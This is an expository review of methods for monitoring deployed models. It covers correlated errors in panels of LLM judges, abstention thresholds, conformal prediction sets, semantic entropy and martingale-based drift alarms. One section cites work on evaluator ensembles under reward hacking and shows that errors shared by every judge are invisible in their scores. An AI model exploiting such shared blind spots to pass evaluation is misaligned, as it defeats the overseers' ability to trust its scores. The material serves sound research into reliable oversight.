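Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

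The nine judges were given 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, and had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

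Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The effective number describes the average error, but an operator can't use it to work out how often every judge is wrong at once. Suppose three judges each get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and any two of them share 25 mistakes, as they would by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Judge A fails on questions 1–50 and judge B on 26–75. If judge C fails on 1–25 and 51–75, the three never fail together. If it fails on 26–50 and 76–100 instead, they all fail on 25 questions.

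In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that their pairwise correlations implied under a standard statistical model. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, so the estimate is uncertain.

The effective number can rise as a panel gets worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) took judges with a known bias toward one answer position and reversed the reference labels on cases where this would make the judges wrong together. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

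### Choosing models from different developers

The usual remedy is to take the second model from another developer, in the hope that different training leads to different mistakes. The best case for it comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels for online shops. Errors were much less correlated across families than within them, and the panel beat every single judge, although it was worth only about 2.6 votes. Other researchers found smaller differences, or none:

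| Study | Correlation, same family or developer | Correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, averages probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared errors. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of false claims together, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the logistic probe, pairs from different families did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The benefit is small because false agreement also depends on each model's error rate. By the formula, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering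 both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

Choosing the least correlated pair of models can let more false claims through. On simple facts, that pair accepted 4.9% of false claims together, while the best pair accepted 0.6%. The least correlated models were also weak, and their extra mistakes outweighed the gain in independence.

Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Having the same developer raised this figure by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

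Newer models also share mistakes. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although the three judges came from different developers, they counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges all appear wrong when the label is wrong. But models often do choose the same wrong answer. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

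Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while three leading judges from different developers reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, where the leading judges were not much better than the small ones, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. In an alarm based on disagreement between models, a weak second model would also often disagree because it was wrong itself.

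Measuring how differently models behave may work better than going by their makers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how much space text-compression software could save by compressing two models' responses together, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Responses with similar structure compress better together. Panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable panels. Choosing models this way needs no labels from the task, but it removes only about one wrong answer in ten.

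If two candidate models are equally accurate, it is reasonable to choose the one from a different developer, but a difference in developer is a poor reason to accept a less accurate model. The developer's name alone can also be a misleading guide to which models share errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

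### An error that every judge makes

However an operator selects the judges, their scores can't reveal an error that all of them share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. If the quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same.

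Disagreement between judges reflects only the part of the error that is specific to each judge, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the part they share. For example, two judges give one report 8 and 7 points out of 10, and another report 5 and 4. The first report may be better by three points. Or both may deserve a 6, and the judges may overrate the first by 1.5 points on average because it sounds confident and underrate the second by 1.5 because it doesn't. The judges differ by one point on each report in either case.

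The consistency floor gets around this limit for some errors because it uses the fact that exactly one of two claims is true, which is not in the scores. For the rest, Afrin and Shihab conclude that the operator needs an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. A stronger language model is a doubtful outside measure because it may share the judges' faults, and any error in its own scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

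*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that two judges and two imperfect outside measures can be enough to estimate the common error, if a single factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common. Sunkavalli tested that assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of language models from six providers, and it failed on both.

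A sample of trusted labels avoids this assumption, but it must include cases on which the models agree, because checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that the models share. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 answers about the company records, chosen at random from those on which both models agree. If 9.1% of all such answers were wrong, as with Kohli's unanimous verdicts, the lawyer would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

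## Abstention and conformal prediction

A model that estimates its own risk of error can pass doubtful cases to a person instead of guessing. How often it does this is also a signal. If a hospital's model normally refers one patient in ten to a doctor and this week refers one in three, the patients have probably changed, and the hospital can see this before it learns any patient's outcome. As with disagreement between models, the signal works only if the model's estimated risk of error rises when its accuracy falls.

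### Answering only above a threshold

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) defines *coverage*, or the answer rate, as the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* as the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers the selective risk.

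Suppose lawyers have checked 1,000 of the language model's answers about company records and found 100 mistakes. A wrong answer costs the user $1,000 on average, and a lawyer charges $150 to answer a question correctly when the model abstains.

| The model answers if its confidence is | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 100 | 10% | $100,000 |
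| 70% or more | 92% | 64 | 7.0% | $76,000 |
| 85% or more | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | $70,000 |
| 95% or more | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | $85,000 |

The cheapest threshold is 85%. In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow gave the general rule that a model should abstain when its probability of error is higher than the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Here that ratio is 150/1,000, or 15%. When its confidence was between 85% and 95%, the model got 30 of 300 questions wrong (10%), so letting it answer costs less than using a lawyer. Between 70% and 85%, it got 24 of 120 wrong (20%), so using a lawyer is cheaper.

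Chow's rule needs the true probability of error, and a language model's confidence is a poor estimate of it. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rate ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. An operator therefore has to measure the error rate at each confidence level on labeled reference data, as the lawyers did.

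Even with a perfect confidence score, a model whose overall error rate μ is above the target α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. It reaches this minimum by abstaining only when it is wrong. To get from 10% to 5% in the example, the model would abstain on 53 questions with a perfect score. With the real score, it abstained on 200, and 140 of the withheld answers were right. Kotte suggests calculating the minimum first. One large model had an average error of 24% at picking out names in news text, so getting that down to 10% by any method would have required abstaining on at least 15.6% of the texts.

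### Prediction sets from 99 reference cases

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer or none. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model.

Suppose a model gives probabilities for four diagnoses (flu, COVID-19, a cold and pneumonia), and the hospital accepts prediction sets that miss the correct diagnosis for 10% of patients.

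1. Take 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the model did not train on.
2. Give each patient a *nonconformity score*, which is higher for more unusual cases. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. With *n* reference cases and a miss rate of α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
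4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible diagnosis and keep those at or below the limit.

If the limit is 0.80 and the model gives a new patient a 55% chance of flu, 30% of COVID-19, 10% of a cold and 5% of pneumonia, the scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The set contains flu and COVID-19. For a patient with a 97% chance of flu, it would contain only flu.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the same set in terms of *conformal p-values*. In its simplest form, the p-value of a diagnosis is

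*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large) / (*n* + 1)

If 24 of the 99 reference scores are 0.70 or higher, COVID-19 has a p-value of 25%. If four are 0.90 or higher, a cold has a p-value of 5%. The set contains every diagnosis with a p-value above 10%.

### How far the guarantee goes

The correct answer is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α. Researchers call this probability coverage, a term they also use for the answer rate, but the two are unrelated. The proof assumes that the new patient and the 99 reference patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, although its sets will be large.

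The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have flu, COVID-19 or a cold, and the sets include the right diagnosis for 94% of them. The other 100 have pneumonia, and the sets include it for only 54% of them. Overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible reference samples. A different sample of 99 patients would give a slightly different limit, and each limit's coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

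Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If pneumonia rises from 10% to 50% of patients and nothing else changes, coverage falls to 74%, the average of 94% for other patients and 54% for those with pneumonia. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that prediction sets met the guarantee on images like the reference data, but not after a change in the images or in how common each diagnosis was. With a separate limit for each diagnosis, the guarantee would still hold under label shift, because patients with a given diagnosis would still be exchangeable with earlier patients who had it, but the hospital would need enough reference cases of every diagnosis.

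### From scores to alarms

Once the hospital has set its limits, it can track the abstention rate and the average set size without labels. A model's probabilities are often more even for unfamiliar patients, so it abstains more and lists more diagnoses. Unlike the share of cases that ATC counts, the abstention rate is not meant to match the error rate. It can rise without the remaining answers getting worse, because the model may be correctly referring more hard cases to doctors. The harm may then be a longer queue for the doctors.

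The distribution of conformal p-values is a third signal. If nothing has changed, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% are at or below 0.10. If far more than 10% are that low, recent cases are more unusual than the reference cases.

The choice of score determines what the hospital can learn from this. The score in the four steps above uses the confirmed diagnosis, so its p-values can't be computed until the labels arrive. Prinster and colleagues compare a monitor that uses outcomes with one that uses only patients' ages, on simulated data about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the outcome monitor raises an alarm, but the age monitor misses this concept shift. The age monitor does react to a harmless rise in the number of young adults.

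Without labels, the hospital has to use scores calculated from inputs and outputs, such as a record's distance from the others or 1 minus the model's highest probability. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain that if the hospital flags every case with a p-value of 5% or less, it will flag a normal case at most 5% of the time, whichever score it uses. With a poor score, the false-alarm rate stays within this limit, but the hospital detects few abnormal cases.

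They also point out that p-values calculated from the same reference sample depend on one another, which affects any alarm that counts low p-values. In a batch of 200 normal patients, about 20 should have a p-value of 10% or less. If the p-values were independent, this count would have a standard deviation of 4.2. With 99 shared reference patients, the standard deviation is 7.3, so a threshold based on the binomial distribution would cause many more false alarms than planned. With 999, it falls to 4.6. Test martingales combine p-values as they arrive.

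### Small sets that miss the right answer

Prediction sets can stay small while they stop containing the right answer. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, set a single limit for 90% coverage on labeled reference data and then measured the coverage on changed data:

| Change | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
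|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of human actions, new people | 88% | 70% | 3.9 of 60 classes |
| Recordings of human actions, another dataset and sensor | 50% | 0% | 0.7 of 5 |
| Everyday objects, from clip art to photographs | 98% | 19% | 1.6 of 65 |
| Objects, from sketches to photographs | 97% | 46% | 4.9 of 345 |

With the other sensor, the sets were suspiciously small, which an operator watching only for larger sets would have missed. An empty set can't contain the right answer, so coverage can't be higher than the share of sets that aren't empty, and that share can't be higher than the average set size. The average size was 0.72, so the operator could have known without any labels that coverage was at most 72%. Set size would not have revealed the problem in the clip-art example, where the sets had a plausible size. Average coverage there was well above the target, yet the sets missed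 one kind of object four times in five.

Separate limits for each class helped in some cases. In the clip-art test, they raised coverage of the worst class to 86% but also doubled the size of the prediction sets. With the new sensor, they changed almost nothing. In the test with sketches, they nearly tripled the size of the sets, and average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%.

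Han and colleagues also prove that if the shift can be of any kind, no label-free method can both guarantee coverage for every class and keep the sets as small as possible. Listing every class each time would guarantee coverage but be useless. As with error rates, the same unlabeled records fit different right answers, so guaranteeing coverage requires larger sets. If a new clinic sends patients whose records make the model almost rule out pneumonia, the hospital must list pneumonia for many of them in case they have it, and the sets are needlessly large if they don't. Guarantees remain possible when the hospital knows what kind of shift it faces, such as label shift.

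Otherwise the hospital needs new labels. The audit that Han and colleagues propose requires at least 49 recent confirmed cases of each of the four diagnoses before the hospital can rule anything out with 95% confidence in all four limits. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, finding 49 cases means following up nearly 1,000 patients.

### Grouping a language model's answers by meaning

A language model can word its answer in countless ways, so there is no short list of candidates to score. *Semantic entropy* measures its uncertainty by asking the same question several times. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version:

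1. Sample *K* answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong together.
3. Calculate the share *p*ₖ of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Suppose a user asks when a company's directors first learned of a leak, and six of the model's ten answers give March, three give April and one gives June. The entropy of these answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if each gave a different month. The model can abstain when the entropy is above a threshold, and an operator can watch for a rise in the average entropy across questions.

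The method works best on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model gives the same wrong month ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

Models often repeat the same wrong answer when sampled several times. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model produced exactly the same text in all ten attempts for about 12% of its false answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time.

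Confident errors seem to come partly from the training that makes models follow instructions and give answers people like. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that all ten sampled answers had the same meaning on 40% of 790 questions about popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. For Qwen3-14B, the share of such questions was 1.0% before this training and 28.5% after it. *HACK* (2025) found that lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, also increases the number of confident errors in Mistral models.

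Larger models also often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used answers collected by 53 members of a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but less consistent, so agreement among its answers was a better sign that they were correct. Results were similar in a small test of newer models, with 48 questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached 80% agreement. A few of the official answers may be wrong.

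Some of this confidence came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions. Changing the order between samples would reveal some errors that repeating the question in the same order misses.

On questions that are easy for a model, agreement among its repeated answers can be excellent evidence that they are correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave several models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. All five of GPT-5's answers agreed on 93% of the questions, and the published figures imply that at most about 1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and a majority vote of the five answers corrected 18 of them, so Ku's description of such models' errors as deterministic fits only the errors that remain after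 a vote. Without labels, an operator can't tell whether unanimous answers are about 99% correct, as here, or about half correct, as with GPT-4.1 on science questions.

Allowing a model to admit ignorance removes many repeated errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested two small models with up to 30 rewordings of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. When the models had to answer, 36% of their errors were persistent, meaning that no variation produced either the right answer or an admission of doubt. When one instruction allowed "I don't know", this share fell to 4%. But seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors that some variation corrected. Results varied widely between detectors, and those that read the model's internal activations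 did better on persistent errors. (Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change from one attempt to the next.)

Repeated errors limit how far abstention can reduce selective risk. Suppose a model gives the same answer all ten times on 600 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those answers are wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy can only accept all 600 or reject them all, so the risk can't fall below 10% unless the model stops answering. Phillips and colleagues saw this with an 8-billion-parameter model on biomedical questions, where no entropy threshold brought the risk below 15% unless the model abstained on almost every question.

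Their remedy is to add a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is correct. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, the probe separated wrong answers from right ones better than semantic entropy did (AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84). For a small Llama model, it did worse (0.81 against 0.88). Combining the two usually worked best. The probe requires labels from the reference period and access to the model's internals.

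### Conformal rules for abstaining

Training a model to abstain fixes how often it does so, whereas an operator can adjust a threshold outside the model at any time. This flexibility need not reduce accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared the two approaches at the same answer rate, and its probe and threshold had a selective risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model to abstain.

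Conformal methods can choose this threshold so that the risk stays below a target. The simplest rule that Kotte tests adds a safety margin to the error rate observed on reference data:

observed risk + √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of reference answers that pass the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the rule approves a threshold it shouldn't. Take the 1,000 company answers again, with a target of 10% and δ = 10%. The rule starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure:

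| Confidence threshold | Observed risk | Margin | Sum | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% | Yes |
| 85% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| 70% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | No |

The model should therefore answer when its confidence is 85% or more. Repeated errors don't undermine this guarantee, because they appear in the reference data and count toward the observed risk. They only make a low risk target harder to meet. For strict targets, a threshold qualified under the most powerful of Kotte's three rules in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, mostly because the models made too many errors to begin with.

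The guarantee again assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the reference questions. Under that condition, *IntroConformal* (2026) kept the error of models that describe images below the guaranteed level on every task it tested, although one of its scores did so by abstaining often. But when Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another where the model's overall error was above the target, the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A version that adjusts its threshold as labels arrive failed just as often. Another monitor correctly declined to approve any of the 16, but it needs the right answer to every question, including those on which the model abstained.

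## Testing continuously while limiting false alarms

A model may stay in use for years, and the people who monitor it will want to check its signals every day. For most of the alarms described so far, the false-alarm rate applies to a single batch of cases, so it gives little idea of how often they will fire falsely over a year.

### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose a hospital compares each week's patient data with its reference data and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. If nothing changes and the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after *n* weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 51% after 14 weeks, 93% after a year and 99% after 90 weeks.

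Pooling all the data since release doesn't limit false alarms if the hospital keeps repeating the test. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and calculated a lower limit for its probability of heads. The limit should be too high, meaning above 60%, in 10% of experiments. It met this standard when they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as the flips came in, the share of experiments in which it was too high at least once soon rose above 10%.

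This kind of repeated testing is common in industry. Some companies that use a language model as a judge check it by comparing its scores with human ones. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary test at the 5% significance level on the most recent scores each time a new one arrived. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset. In runs where the judge changed, 16 of the 60 alarms came before the change.

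The hospital could make each successive test stricter, for example by running the first at 3%, the second at a quarter of that, the third at a ninth, and so on, so that the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%. But the hundredth test would then raise an alarm only at a p-value below about 0.0003%, so it would have very little power. If the tests use pooled data, this correction is also stricter than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data and are much less likely to raise separate false alarms than the correction assumes.

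### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A *test martingale* avoids the problem by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. Every bet must be fair if the null hypothesis is true, so the gambler's wealth can't grow on average while nothing changes. If it grows a lot, something has probably changed.

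Suppose that each patient has a p-value that is low when the patient is unusual, and that these values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. A simple bet on low p-values multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − (*p* − 0.5)

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 1.45, one of 0.5 leaves it the same, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. The average over all p-values is 1, so the bet is fair.

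The alarm fires when wealth reaches a threshold *c*. If *c* is 100 and every patient has a p-value of 0.05, the alarm fires at the thirteenth patient, when wealth rises from about 86 (1.45¹²) to about 125 (1.45¹³). A less extreme change takes longer to detect. If the p-values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, wealth typically grows by 24% per patient and reaches 100 after about 22 patients.

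*Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits false alarms:

P(wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 100. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so average wealth is still at most 1. If more than 1% of gamblers reached 100, their wealth alone would bring the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%, no matter how many patients arrive or how often the hospital checks. On the data where Li's repeated 5% test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs, a betting test raised one in 3%.

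The gambler may change the bet at any time, as long as the choice depends only on p-values already seen. The bet 1 + (*p* − 0.5) makes money when p-values are too high, which could happen if a broken sensor keeps sending the same ordinary reading. Splitting the money between this bet and one that makes money when p-values are too low covers both possibilities.

It can be hard to know in advance what kind of change in text to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes betting monitors that keep learning from the text already seen, using either numerical representations of it or concepts suggested by a language model. On three real datasets, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, they detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same level of false alarms. The guarantee on false alarms is only approximate,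 but 30 reference cases were enough to control them in the experiments.

### Conformal test martingales

The bets are fair only if each new p-value can't be predicted from earlier ones. Conformal p-values from a fixed reference sample fail this condition because they depend on one another. A *conformal test martingale* solves this by adding each case to the comparison group as it arrives. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever the cases are independent and come from one distribution (Vovk, 2020, *Testing randomness*). This is true for any nonconformity score, as long as ties are broken at random.

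Vovk tested the method on 9,298 handwritten digits that were known not to be in random order. A digit scored high if it looked more like digits with other labels than like digits with its own label. The martingale ended at about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, and Vovk judged that a digit classifier would definitely have needed retraining after about the 2,400th digit. When Vovk shuffled the digits into random order, the martingale ended at 0.014.

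A smaller example used 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company. The gambler kept a histogram of past p-values and bet that future ones would follow the same pattern. The gambler's wealth reached 100.5, but no version of this martingale gave clear evidence of a change before the 650th absence.

The score in the digit example uses labels. With a label-free score, the martingale can detect only changes that affect that score.

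Adding new cases to the comparison group can hide a change, because the group gradually fills with changed cases and later ones then look normal. If the alarm has not fired by then, it may never fire. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a remedy by Shaer and colleagues that keeps the reference sample fixed and charges the gambler for the resulting uncertainty. The charge depends on how far the sample might be from the true distribution. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, this distance is at most 0.043, so the gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than that. With 100 cases, the required difference is 0.136. The overall false alarm limit must also allow for the 5% chance that the sample is further from the true distribution than assumed, so if the alarm itself has a limit of 5%, the overall limit is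 just under 10%.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the penalty by calculating exactly how each new score depends on the earlier ones. If many recent scores have fallen between two neighboring reference scores, that gap is probably wider than it looked, and the next score is more likely to fall there too. A simple formula gives the exact probability, which can be used to set fair odds for the gambler.

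None of these methods reliably limits false alarms if the cases depend on one another even when nothing has changed. For example, patients with the same infection may arrive in clusters, and the resulting run of similar scores would look like evidence of a change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this difficulty in forecasting models that keep adapting after release. Dependence among the forecast errors can carry over into the monitor's scores, and the adaptation can make it stronger. Ville's inequality still holds in such cases, but it assumes that the bets are fair, and the dependence makes them unfair.

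### Changes that come late

A gambler who keeps betting while nothing changes usually loses money. With the simple bet above, one p-value of 0.05 and one of 0.95 multiply wealth by 1.45 × 0.55, or about 0.8, even though they average 0.5. Typical wealth falls by 4.4% per normal case, while average wealth stays at 1 because a few gamblers get lucky. After 100 normal cases, typical wealth is about 0.01, and the gambler has to win back the loss before the alarm can fire.

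Liu and colleagues solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler's share stays in cash until that time, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The table uses the simple bet and the shares that Liu and colleagues propose, and shows how many consecutive p-values of 0.05 are needed to reach a wealth of 100.

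| Normal cases before the change | One gambler | A new gambler for every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | at most 16 |
| 100 | 25 | at most 35 |
| 1,000 | 135 | at most 43 |
| 10,000 | 1,230 | at most 51 |

With one gambler who always makes the same bet, the detection delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, but with many gamblers it grows only with the logarithm of that time. Liu and colleagues prove that no alarm that limits the chance of ever firing falsely can avoid this logarithmic growth, even if its designer knows exactly what the data will look like before and after the change.

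The full method also adjusts the size of its bets. In a test that tracked a classifier's uncertainty about photographs, it had 1,000 reference images, and the photographs switched from normal to damaged after 8,000 images. It detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method with a fixed reference sample. The earlier method was faster when the change came after only 125 images, because its designers had it wait before placing any bets.

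In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) found the same weakness in standard conformal test martingales and also fixed it with restarts. In one of their simulations, the restarted version detected the latest change about 350 times faster. They prove that no method with the same guarantee can have a delay that grows more slowly for late changes.

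An operator who can accept an occasional false alarm may prefer a weaker guarantee on the *average run length*, the average number of cases before the first false alarm. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, each new case brings a new gambler with a full unit of wealth instead of a share of one unit. The alarm fires when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches *c*, and the average run length is at least *c*. A hospital with 100 patients a day and a *c* of 20,000 would wait at least 200 days on average for a false alarm. In return, the detection delay no longer has to grow with the time before the change. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that an alarm that often fires in the first week can still have a long average run length if it otherwise runs for years without firing. Their version also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first *m* cases to *m*/*c*.

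### WATCH

Standard conformal test martingales react to harmless changes in the inputs. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore changes it can adapt to. It runs two martingales. The main one scores each case by comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer, so it needs labels. The other scores how unusual the inputs are and can run without labels. In a hospital that learns outcomes after two weeks, the main martingale is always at least two weeks behind.

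When the companion detects a change in the inputs, WATCH starts to apply importance reweighting to the comparison cases. To estimate the weights, it trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The main martingale then tests whether the new patients' outcomes fit this reweighted group. Prinster and colleagues interpret the result as follows:

| Main martingale (labels) | Companion (inputs only) | Interpretation |
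|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| Quiet | Fires | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Fires | Fires | Covariate shift too severe to adapt to |
| Fires | Quiet | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong when several things change at once. If flu spreads in the earlier example, more patients have fevers, and a patient with a fever is more likely to have flu. Both martingales could raise alarms, which the table lists as a severe covariate shift, although this is label shift and the model's error rate hasn't changed.

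The first four versions of the paper also wrongly stated that the reweighted p-values are always independent if the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected version adds a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which allows a new case to depend on which cases came before but not on their order. For example, a ward would meet this condition if it stopped admitting flu patients once it had had twenty of them, but not if it turned a patient away because the previous one had flu. The covariate shift that WATCH tests for meets the condition automatically, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. However, the false-alarm guarantee still requires accurate weights, and an alarm may only mean that WATCH estimated them badly.

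In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 cases, which made the prediction sets contain the right answer more often. A standard conformal test martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted and did not. On photographs, the standard martingale quickly raised an alarm when fewer than half the images had slight changes in brightness. WATCH raised no alarm then, or when 60% of the images had moderate changes, but it did when 70% had severe ones.

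### From any change to a harmful one

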